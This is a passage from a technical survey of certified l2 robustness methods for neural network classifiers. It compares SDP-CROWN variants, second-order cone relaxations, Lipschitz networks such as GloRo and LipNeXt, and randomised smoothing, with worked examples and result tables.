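The best choice is $\lambda = 1/\sqrt2$, which gives $h = -0.707$ instead of $-1$. The minimum over the ball is then $-0.707 - 0.707 = -1.414$, the exact value. Ordinary bound propagation could not certify the classification with a lead of $1.5 + f(x)$, but that lead is now proven to be at least 0.086.

For a single layer of ReLUs and any ball centred at zero, Chiu and colleagues prove that the largest valid constant with α-CROWN's slopes is $-\rho\,\|\min(g, 0)\|_2$. The ordinary constant is $-\rho\,\|\min(g, 0)\|_1$. The l1 norm of a vector with $n$ entries is at most $\sqrt n$ times its l2 norm, so the gain is at most a factor of $\sqrt n$. (One passage in the paper has "at least", but the proof gives "at most".) For other centres and for deeper networks, the evidence is experimental.

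In one small three-layer example, the output equals $-|x_1 - x_2|$ on the unit ball around $(1, 1)$. Ordinary bound propagation gives a lower bound of $-2$, while SDP-CROWN gives $-\sqrt2$, the true minimum.

To apply the theorem at a hidden layer, the verifier needs a ball that contains all of that layer's pre-activations. The ball is centred on the pre-activations at the input itself. (The paper's appendix gives a centre that leaves out the ReLUs, which would be wrong whenever a unit is off.) The radius is $\rho$ times the product of the layer norms so far. If this product is large, the ball is too big to be useful, so the method depends on how the network was trained.

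### Results on networks trained for small Lipschitz constants

Chiu and colleagues kept the product of layer norms small in their test networks by first training each one normally, then training a fresh copy to imitate its outputs while penalizing large matrix norms. The table adds SDP-CROWN's VRA on the same 200 images to the previous section's comparison, with the average time per image in brackets.

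| Network | l2 radius | Upper limit | SDP-CROWN | Best branch-and-bound method | Product of layer norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 54% | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 41% (173 s) | 29% |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.3 | 84% | 79.5% (88 s) | 0% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 24/255 | 55.5% | 49% (12 s) | 20% (210 s) | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 24/255 | 59.5% | 49.5% (16 s) | 3% (290 s) | 33% |
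| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 24/255 | 47% | 42.5% (10 s) | 36% (101 s) | 36.5% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5% (73 s) | 6% (286 s) | 47.5% |

On the large CIFAR-10 network, α-CROWN alone verified 2.5%. Changing the constants and almost nothing else in the calculation raised this to 63.5%.

The new bound's contribution to these results varies. On the large MNIST network, the simple product of layer norms came within 2.5 percentage points of SDP-CROWN, so most of the success there came from the training. On CIFAR-10, the new bound added between 6 and 16.5 points. The training also lowered accuracy. The fully connected MNIST network classified only 79% of images correctly, which is poor for such an easy dataset.

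SDP-CROWN did worst on that same network. The network has only 200 hidden units, few enough for the branch-and-bound methods to verify 36% to 41% of images. A full semidefinite solver verified 53%, almost the upper limit, but took 18 minutes per image. A linear-programming verifier reached only 9%, even with the tightest ranges it could compute for each unit, which suggests that the main problem was the linear relaxation and not the quality of the ranges.

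### Networks trained without that restriction

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to networks trained without a penalty on the matrix norms. The products of the norms are between 325 and 1,132 for these networks, compared with 0.8 to 5.1 for the earlier ones. On the MNIST network with the largest product, multiplying by the norms would turn an l2 ball of radius 0.15 around an image into a ball of radius 170 at the output, which is too large to give useful bounds on the scores.

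The first cause of lost precision is the shape of the enclosing set. A weight matrix turns a ball into an ellipsoid, usually tilted and much narrower in some directions than others. The original SDP-CROWN encloses this ellipsoid in a ball or an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the units. After rescaling, the enclosing set can be wider than the true set by a factor equal to the ratio of the matrix's largest stretch to its smallest. The new method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, keeps the tilted ellipsoid by representing it as the image of the previous layer's set under the weights. This set is exact at the first layer.

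The second cause is the slope $g$, which the original method takes from α-CROWN, where it was chosen for a box. Suppose $c = -1$ and a single unit's pre-activation lies within 0.5 of 1, so the unit is always on. The natural slope is $-1$ with a constant of zero, but the theorem's best constant for this slope is $-0.0625$, so the computed minimum is $-1.5625$ instead of the true minimum, $-1.5$. With slope 0, the theorem gives exactly $-1.5$. Affine-image SDP-CROWN optimises the slopes along with the other parameters, and it also uses each unit's separate range.

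The tilted ellipsoid makes the calculation harder. The multiplier $\lambda$ becomes a list with one value for each unit, and a valid bound needs a number $\sigma$ at least as large as the largest eigenvalue of

$$D W^\top \Lambda W D,$$

where $\Lambda$ and $D$ are diagonal matrices of the multipliers and of the previous ellipsoid's half-widths. Computing with this condition exactly would mean solving a large semidefinite program at every step. The original method settled for a crude bound, the largest multiplier times the square of the norm of $WD$. The new one uses the largest weighted sum of absolute values along any row. By Gershgorin's theorem this is never smaller than the largest eigenvalue, and it is close to it if most of the matrix's weight is on the diagonal. Convolutions help here, because two pixels interact in $W^\top \Lambda W$ only if some filter window covers both, which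 leaves most entries zero.

The table below shows the results on the five unrestricted networks. The last column is for the new bound combined with branch and bound, with a limit of 150 seconds per image.

| Network | l2 radius | Upper limit | BICCOS | Original SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image, with branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.15 | 98% | 30.5% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% |
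| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.25 | 98.5% | 3.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 75.5% | 25% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 63.5% | 13.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 53% | 13.5% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% |

The product of layer norms verified no images on any of the networks. The most striking result is for the adversarially trained MNIST network, which had a VRA of 96.5% and an ordinary accuracy of 98.5%, so in this test provable l2 robustness came with little loss of accuracy. The combined method took 7 seconds per image on this network and 40 to 49 seconds on the CIFAR-10 networks. On CIFAR-10, its VRA is still 11 to 14.5 points below the upper limit. These runs used the tilted ellipsoid only at the first layer, and the method supports only ReLU networks.

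With branching, the new method also verified 49.5% of images on the fully connected MNIST network from the earlier test, taking 8 seconds per image. The attack showed that at most 50.5% of images were robust. This conflicts with the 53% reported for the semidefinite solver, because the later test used the same network and radius, and a sound verifier cannot certify an image that has an adversarial example. Either a few of the solver's certificates were false, perhaps because it solved its programs only approximately, or the two tests differed in some way that the papers do not mention.

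### Second-order cones and cascades

*Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a relaxation intermediate between linear and semidefinite programs. It adds variables for only a few products of units, at most 32 per hidden layer, and requires only 2 × 2 matrices to be positive semidefinite. Each of these requirements is a second-order cone constraint, which solvers handle much faster than a semidefinite constraint on one large matrix.

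The experiments covered only l-infinity perturbations. On an MNIST network with 500 hidden units at radius 0.1, linear programming certified 12.3% of images, the second-order method 52.3% and a full semidefinite solver 86.2%. The second-order method took 19 seconds per image and the semidefinite solver about five and a half hours. On convolutional networks trained for certification, the second-order method usually certified a percentage point or two more images than α,β-CROWN, but on CIFAR-10 it took about 305 seconds per image, compared with 120 for α,β-CROWN.

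The approach should extend easily to l2. It already has a variable for the square of each input, so an l2 ball would add one linear constraint on those variables. But the constraints on the products still rely on a separate range for each unit, so some of the looseness from enclosing the ball in a box would remain, though how much is unknown without an experiment.

Cascades save time by running slow verifiers less often. Since any sound certificate is enough, Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, run the fastest verifier first and pass on only the images it fails to certify. In one l-infinity test on MNIST, running linear programming before a semidefinite solver cut the time from 156 to 72 minutes. It also raised the share of certified images from 22% to 36%, because the semidefinite solver failed to converge on some images that linear programming could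 certify.

In the paper on second-order cones, Maleki and colleagues apply the same idea to each rival class separately. An image may need the semidefinite solver for only one or two of its nine rival classes, and the checks on the others can stop earlier. On the network with 500 hidden units, this cut the average time from 329 to 71 minutes while still certifying 86.2% of images. Removing constraints that contributed little reduced the time further to 45 minutes.

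Images that have adversarial examples fail every stage of a cascade, so the cascade saves no computation on them, and it makes sense to run an attack before the cascade. For l2, the single-region certificate would be a natural first stage, since it needs little more than a forward pass.

### What a fair comparison with region search would need

No published test compares SDP-CROWN and region search on the same networks. Fromherz and colleagues did not compare FGP with β-CROWN, which appeared the same year, and the SDP-CROWN experiments include no region-search method.

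The published numbers allow only a rough comparison, because the networks, training and hardware all differ. At l2 radius 0.25 on MNIST, FGP reached a VRA of 82% on a network with 60 hidden units and left 43 of 100 images undecided on one with 120. At the same radius, affine-image SDP-CROWN with branching reached 96.5% on a convolutional network with 4,804 hidden units. These differences are unlikely to fully explain how the newer method could handle 40 times as many units as FGP's 120-unit network. However, FGP took only 0.012 seconds per image on the 60-unit network, while the newer method took 7 seconds on its larger one.

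A fair test would run both kinds of method in both settings. SDP-CROWN with branching should be able to handle FGP's small networks, though it is unclear whether it can match FGP's speed. The fully connected MNIST network with 200 hidden units is small enough to try with FGP or GeoCert, although its radius of 1.0 is four times the radius at which FGP was timing out. The test should also count proven adversarial examples, which FGP finds during its search but SDP-CROWN needs a separate attack to find. It should include exact distances too, which GeoCert computes directly but a fixed-radius verifier can only approximate by bisecting on the radius.

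The two approaches could also work together. LayerCert's warm start uses CROWN's linear lower bound on the score lead. SDP-CROWN produces a bound of the same form that is tighter on a ball, so LayerCert could use it without changing the rest of the search. The benefit should be largest in l2, where LayerCert gained little from interval pruning.

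## Networks built to have l2 certificates

A verifier has to take a network as it is, but the proof can be very simple if the person who wants a certificate can also choose the classifier. Lipschitz networks limit how fast the scores can change, and randomised smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies of the input. Neither method requires a search through activation regions.

### The certificate from the score margin

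The scores of a network are $L$-Lipschitz in l2 if any two inputs satisfy

$$\|f(x') - f(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|x' - x\|_2.$$

Let $M(x)$ be the margin, the lead of the predicted class $c$ over the runner-up. Then

$$r = \frac{M(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

is a certified radius. To see why, write the lead of $c$ over a rival $s$ as the dot product of the scores with a vector that has 1 in position $c$, $-1$ in position $s$ and zeros elsewhere. This vector has l2 norm $\sqrt2$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality a change $\delta$ lowers the lead by at most $\sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|_2$. The lead starts at $M(x)$ or more and stays positive as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < r$.

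If a 1-Lipschitz network outputs scores 3.0, 2.2 and 0.5, the margin is 0.8 and the certified radius is $0.8/\sqrt2 \approx 0.57$. The margin is divided by $\sqrt2$ because the Lipschitz bound limits the l2 norm of the change in all the scores together. Bounding each score separately would allow the top score to fall and the runner-up to rise by the full distance at once, so the margin would be divided by 2 and the radius would be only 0.4.

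A large margin guarantees a large certified radius only if $L$ is small. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network certified the same image to a radius of about 0.24.

### Why l2 is convenient

Luo and colleagues prove that when layers follow one another, the product of their Lipschitz constants is a valid $L$ for the whole network. The l2 constant of a weight matrix is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU has constant 1.

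The product of the layers' spectral norms can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Their composition is the identity, so the true constant is 1, but each layer has spectral norm 2 and the product is 4. Orthogonal matrices avoid this overestimate. If $W^\top W = I$, then $\|Wx\|_2^2 = x^\top W^\top W x = \|x\|_2^2$, so each layer preserves every length and successive layers cannot stretch different directions.

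The only square matrices that preserve every l-infinity length are those that just reorder coordinates and flip signs, so they cannot mix pixels. A rotation by 45 degrees, for example, can stretch an l-infinity distance by $\sqrt2$.

### What a global constant leaves out

Using one slope bound everywhere gives a smaller certificate for the two-unit network from earlier sections. At the origin, the network's steepest slope certifies a radius of 0.447, slightly less than the single-region certificate of 0.5. (The lead is already a score difference, so the factor $\sqrt2$ does not apply.) The product of the layer norms is $2 \times \sqrt2 \approx 2.83$, which certifies only $1/2.83 \approx 0.354$.

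The loss is much greater at $(-100, -100)$, where the single-region certificate is 98 but the global constant certifies only $3/\sqrt5 \approx 1.34$, because the network is steep elsewhere.

In principle, training can remove much of this loss. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, prove that if local Lipschitz constants certify a finite set of points at radius $\varepsilon$, then some other function gives those points the same classes and certifies them with its global constant. Two certified points of different classes must be more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, since otherwise their midpoint would have both classes. One can therefore draw a boundary halfway between the classes and use the distance to it as a score with slope 1 everywhere. The theorem does not show that training will find such a function, or that the product of layer norms will be close to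 the function's true Lipschitz constant.

### From region search to GloRo

Klas Leino and Matt Fredrikson, two of GloRo's three developers, had also developed FGP. FGP already relied on training to handle its largest networks. GloRo, their next method, relies almost entirely on training and drops FGP's search. The GloRo paper lists FGP among the techniques that take far longer than a forward pass even on small models.

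A GloRo network has one extra output, which means "not certified at radius $\varepsilon$":

$$f_\bot(x) = \max_{s \ne c}\,\big(f_s(x) + \varepsilon K_{cs}\big).$$

$K_{cs}$ bounds how fast the lead of $c$ over $s$ can change, so $f_\bot$ is the highest score another class could reach relative to $c$ within the ball. If $f_c(x)$ is still larger, the network is locally robust at $x$. For the scores 3.0, 2.2 and 0.5, with $K_{cs} = \sqrt2$, the extra score $f_\bot$ is 2.91 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, so the input is certified. At $\varepsilon = 0.6$ it is 3.05, so the network abstains.

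The extra class is never the correct label in the training data. An ordinary classification loss therefore penalises the network when it classifies an image correctly but cannot certify it, and training reduces this loss by raising the margin or lowering the Lipschitz bound. After training, the bound is fixed and each certificate takes one forward pass.

On CIFAR-10 at l2 radius 36/255 (about 0.14), GloRo had a VRA of 58.4%, against 51.3% for the best earlier deterministic method, which used local Lipschitz bounds. With GloRo, Leino and colleagues certified all 10,000 test images in 0.4 seconds. Wong and Kolter's method took about 42 minutes, and randomised smoothing took more than ten hours.

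The global bound was still loose. For the CIFAR-10 network it was 15.8, while the steepest slope an optimiser found anywhere was 11.0. The slopes it found inside the balls around test images averaged 3.7. Replacing 15.8 with 11.0 would have raised the VRA from 58% to 64%, but 11.0 is only a lower bound on the true constant, so it cannot support a certificate.

The usual algorithm for computing the norms, the power method, approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early makes every certified radius too large. Underestimating the norm by 1% in each of ten layers inflates the radius by about 11%. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes work by Tobler and colleagues that found exploitable flaws in GloRo's reference code. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58 although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance.

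### LipNeXt

For several years, Lipschitz networks stayed small because keeping matrices orthogonal during training was slow. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled them to two billion parameters. LipNeXt starts with orthogonal matrices and updates each one by multiplying it by another orthogonal matrix close to the identity. That second matrix is the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix $A$ (one with $A^\top = -A$),

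$$\exp(A) = I + A + \tfrac12 A^2 + \dots$$

Training steps in large networks are small, so two to four terms after the identity are usually enough. Once per pass through the data, the program replaces each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one, which removes the accumulated error.

LipNeXt, which has no convolutions, combines information from neighbouring positions by shifting a quarter of the channels by one pixel, in four directions, and mixing the channels with orthogonal matrices. A shift only moves numbers, so it preserves the l2 norm. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

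Hu and colleagues justify the design with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves the norm only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. (This is true when the image is at least $2k - 1$ pixels wide for a $k \times k$ filter, but not in general. On a ring of four pixels, the filter $\tfrac12(-1, 1, 1, 1)$ also preserves the norm.)

The activation function takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. It is piecewise linear, so the blocks divide the input space into regions, and on each region every block is an orthogonal map. The blocks therefore lack the flat regions where a ReLU network is more robust than its global Lipschitz constant implies. The final pooling layer takes l2 norms over the image, so it is not piecewise linear.

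The CIFAR-10 results are:

| Parameters | Extra generated images | Accuracy | VRA at 36/255 | VRA at 72/255 | VRA at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without extra data, the larger network did worse at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding images generated by a diffusion model corrected this.

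On ImageNet, separate LipNeXt models were trained for two radii. The two-billion-parameter versions reached a VRA of 41.2% at radius 36/255, with 57.0% accuracy, and 22.4% at radius 1, with 41.0% accuracy. The best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison had a VRA of 14.2% at radius 1. The gain at 36/255 is slight, since an earlier network with 86 million parameters had reached 40.7%. That network used generated images, which LipNeXt did not use on ImageNet.

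LipNeXt trains in low-precision arithmetic, and *Lipschitz Thinking* points out that its Lipschitz constant of 1 is then only as reliable as that arithmetic. The approach also excludes standard transformers, because attention multiplies parts of the input by each other and so has no global Lipschitz constant.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, begin with any classifier $F$, called the base classifier, and define a new one by majority vote:

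$$G(x) = \operatorname{argmax}_c\; P\big(F(x + \eta) = c\big).$$

The noise $\eta$ adds an independent Gaussian value with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel. If the top class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, the smoothed classifier $G$ keeps its answer within the l2 radius

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. In practice one usually sets $p_B = 1 - p_A$, which gives $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a class that wins 90% of the votes has a certified radius of 0.64, and one that wins 99% has a radius of 1.16.

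The proof for two classes asks how badly the vote could change when an attacker moves $x$ by $\delta$. Among all base classifiers that give class A probability $p_A$ at $x$, the worst one puts all of A's share on the side facing away from $\delta$. Its decision boundary is a hyperplane perpendicular to $\delta$, at distance $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$. Moving by $\delta$ lowers A's probability to

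$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which is above one half exactly when $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The radius is therefore the ordinary distance from a point to a hyperplane, and for a linear base classifier it is exact.

Gaussian noise gives an l2 certificate because its density depends only on the l2 distance from the centre, so shifts of equal length have the same effect in every direction. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger set can be certified from the probabilities alone, because for any $\delta$ longer than the certified radius, the vote changes for some base classifier with the same probabilities at $x$.

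Smoothing also gives a Lipschitz bound. For any base classifier, the function $\Phi^{-1}(P(F(x+\eta) = c))$ has Lipschitz constant $1/\sigma$, which depends only on the noise, whereas a Lipschitz network's constant comes from its weights. *Lipschitz Thinking* derives the radius from this bound.

### Sampling cost and error

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They classify 100 noisy copies of an image to guess the top class, then 100,000 more to find a lower confidence limit for its probability. The procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius in which $G$ is not robust. On 10,000 images, up to ten certificates would be wrong on average.

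The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same class, the lower confidence limit on that class's probability is about 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed $3.8\sigma$. With 10,000 copies, the maximum radius is $3.2\sigma$.

Certification took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, so Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 ImageNet images. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 would take more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Predicting a class without a radius takes only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. But an attacker can try to make the program abstain by looking for inputs where the vote is nearly tied.

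The base classifier must learn to classify noisy images. On a 224 × 224 colour image, noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ has an l2 length of about 97, roughly 200 times the radius of 0.5 at which Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images. More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy. They certified 37% of images at radius 1, with 57% accuracy on unperturbed images, and 12% at radius 3, where accuracy on unperturbed images was 44%.

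These 2019 smoothing figures are still higher than LipNeXt's. At radius 1, smoothing certifies 37% of images and LipNeXt 22.4%. Every image certified at 0.5 is also certified at 36/255, so smoothing certifies at least 49% at 36/255, compared with LipNeXt's 41.2%. The smoothing test used few images, but sampling error is unlikely to explain gaps this large. LipNeXt's advantage is that its certificate has no statistical error and needs only one forward pass.

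### Work from 2025 and 2026

Much recent work on smoothing tries to reduce the computation it needs. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proposes a better confidence interval and tests it on ImageNet with 10,000 samples per image instead of 100,000. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote, then calibrates its predictions once so that the radii hold with high probability. Such calibration normally gives a guarantee on average over inputs like the calibration data, which is weaker than a separate guarantee for each image.

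*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing. It calculates the effect of the noise from a linear approximation of the network around the input. This approximation is exact only within the input's activation region, and the noisy copies can land far outside it. In the ordinarily trained MNIST network of Lee and colleagues, the nearest activation hyperplane was typically 0.0006 away, while noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ moves an MNIST image by about 7. A sound certificate therefore also has to bound the approximation error.

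*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a weaker guarantee, that a detector rejects adversarial inputs rather than that the class never changes. If an attack of size at most $\varepsilon$ moves an image into a new class, that class had no lead at the original image, so its lead is now at most $\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$. Rejecting every input whose top class has a lead that small therefore catches every successful attack within $\varepsilon$. With a valid global $L$, this is the same test as GloRo's extra class.

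For ordinary pretrained networks, Zhang and colleagues estimate $L$ locally, so the guarantee depends on that estimate. On one CIFAR-10 network, the detectors rejected every adversarial example in the tests, and 62% to 82% of those rejections had a formal certificate. The main drawback is that the detectors also reject clean images. At radius 0.5, one detector rejected 93.6% of them, or 32.2% after adversarial training of the classifier.

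### What each method certifies

The table compares these classifiers with region search. For region search, times are medians in l2 tests.

| | GeoCert | FGP | Lipschitz networks | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier certified | the original network | the original network | a new network with constrained layers or a penalised Lipschitz bound | a new classifier, the vote over noisy copies |
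| Guarantee | deterministic | deterministic | deterministic | probabilistic, usually 99.9% |
| Radius | exact | yes, no or unknown at a fixed radius; a variant gives a lower bound | lower bound | lower bound |
| Cost per input | 11 s with 60 hidden units | 0.01 to 7 s with 60 to 180 hidden units | one forward pass | about 100,000 forward passes; 110 s on ImageNet |
| Largest network in the tests described | 2,000 hidden units, after MMR training | a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, after ReLU-stability training | 2 billion parameters | a 50-layer network for ImageNet; no limit in principle |

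The first row matters most to someone who already has a network in use. A Lipschitz certificate for a replacement network does not apply to the old one. Smoothing can use the old network as its base classifier, but the certificate covers only the vote, which is usually inaccurate if the network was not trained on noisy images.

The methods can also be combined. Leino and colleagues suggest using a slower verifier as a fallback for images that the global bound cannot certify. SDP-CROWN could be that verifier, since it certified many CIFAR-10 images that the product of the layer norms could not. The activation function that Leino and colleagues prefer for GloRo networks sorts pairs of values, which ReLUs can reproduce, so a region search could also be used on the same network if it were small enough.
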